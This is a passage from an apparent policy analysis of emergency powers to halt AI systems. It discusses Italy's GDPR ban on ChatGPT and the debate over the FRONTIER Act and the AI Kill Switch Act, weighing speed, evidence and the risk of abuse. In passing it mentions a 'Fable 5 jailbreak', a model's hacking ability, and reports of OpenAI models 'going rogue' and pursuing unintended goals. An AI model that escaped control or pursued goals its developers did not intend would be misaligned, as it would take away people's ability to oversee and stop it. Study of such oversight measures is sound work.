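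The Garante used Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities temporarily ban the processing of personal data. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgent procedure, and the other members had to ratify it afterwards. The order cited these suspected violations: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages.

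The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time. Otherwise, the authority in the country hosting those headquarters would normally have taken the lead, though the GDPR has an urgent procedure for exceptional cases.

On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI published more information about how it used data, gave Europeans a form to object to their data being used in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It restored access on 28 April, four weeks after the block. The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

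The Garante's order came about as fast as the Fable 5 letter and had a clearer legal basis. But the Garante could act only because ChatGPT processed personal data, and it had no authority over the model's hacking ability. Other companies' products that used OpenAI's technology, such as Microsoft's Bing, stayed available. A privacy regulator would have no grounds to stop a dangerous system that processed no personal data about people in Europe.

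### The dispute over a dedicated shutdown power

Supporters of a shutdown law argue that officials shouldn't have to look for legal authority during an emergency. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu's demand for "clear authority and process". A specific statute would largely remove the major-questions objection, and it could cover an American model that harms Americans at home, a situation that export controls and IEEPA fit poorly. The bill's supporters add in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that no law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down.

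The main objection to a shutdown power is that officials could abuse it for political ends. A federal judge found in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and a shutdown power would give officials a much more damaging way to do the same. A President could threaten to shut down a developer's main product to win concessions in an unrelated dispute.

Supporters can reply that officials already have such leverage through export-control letters, with no public findings and little judicial review. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to publish its final orders and notify Congress of every order within three days, and it would close off at least some of the alternatives. This reply is good for final orders but weaker for the first 45 days, when the public may not see the order and a court can't examine the evidence. Early review by a judge, perhaps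 in private, would remove much of the danger without preventing an immediate halt.

Officials could also make an honest mistake, and a shutdown can hurt people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. A hospital, for example, might lose software it needs to schedule operations. Neither bill's emergency provisions offer compensation.

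Both bills would allow narrower measures. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could restrict a single use or group of users. Before writing its rules under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consider slower service, disabled functions and a switch to backup systems. These options help only if developers have already built and tested them. Anthropic had not done this with nationality checks in June.

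The hardest disagreement is over evidence. Officials have to act before they understand a new danger, and even specialists disagreed about the Fable 5 jailbreak after reading the test report. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring that an incident has already occurred, but waiting for one may be too late. The Act also defines losing control very broadly, including any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, which could describe an ordinary malfunction.

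The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act earlier on a preliminary judgment, then require better evidence for a longer order. This seems a more sensible way to handle uncertainty, since a mistaken order would at least expire. Commerce would still need people who can test the model within those 45 days, and setting a deadline and giving the Secretary authority would not make them available.
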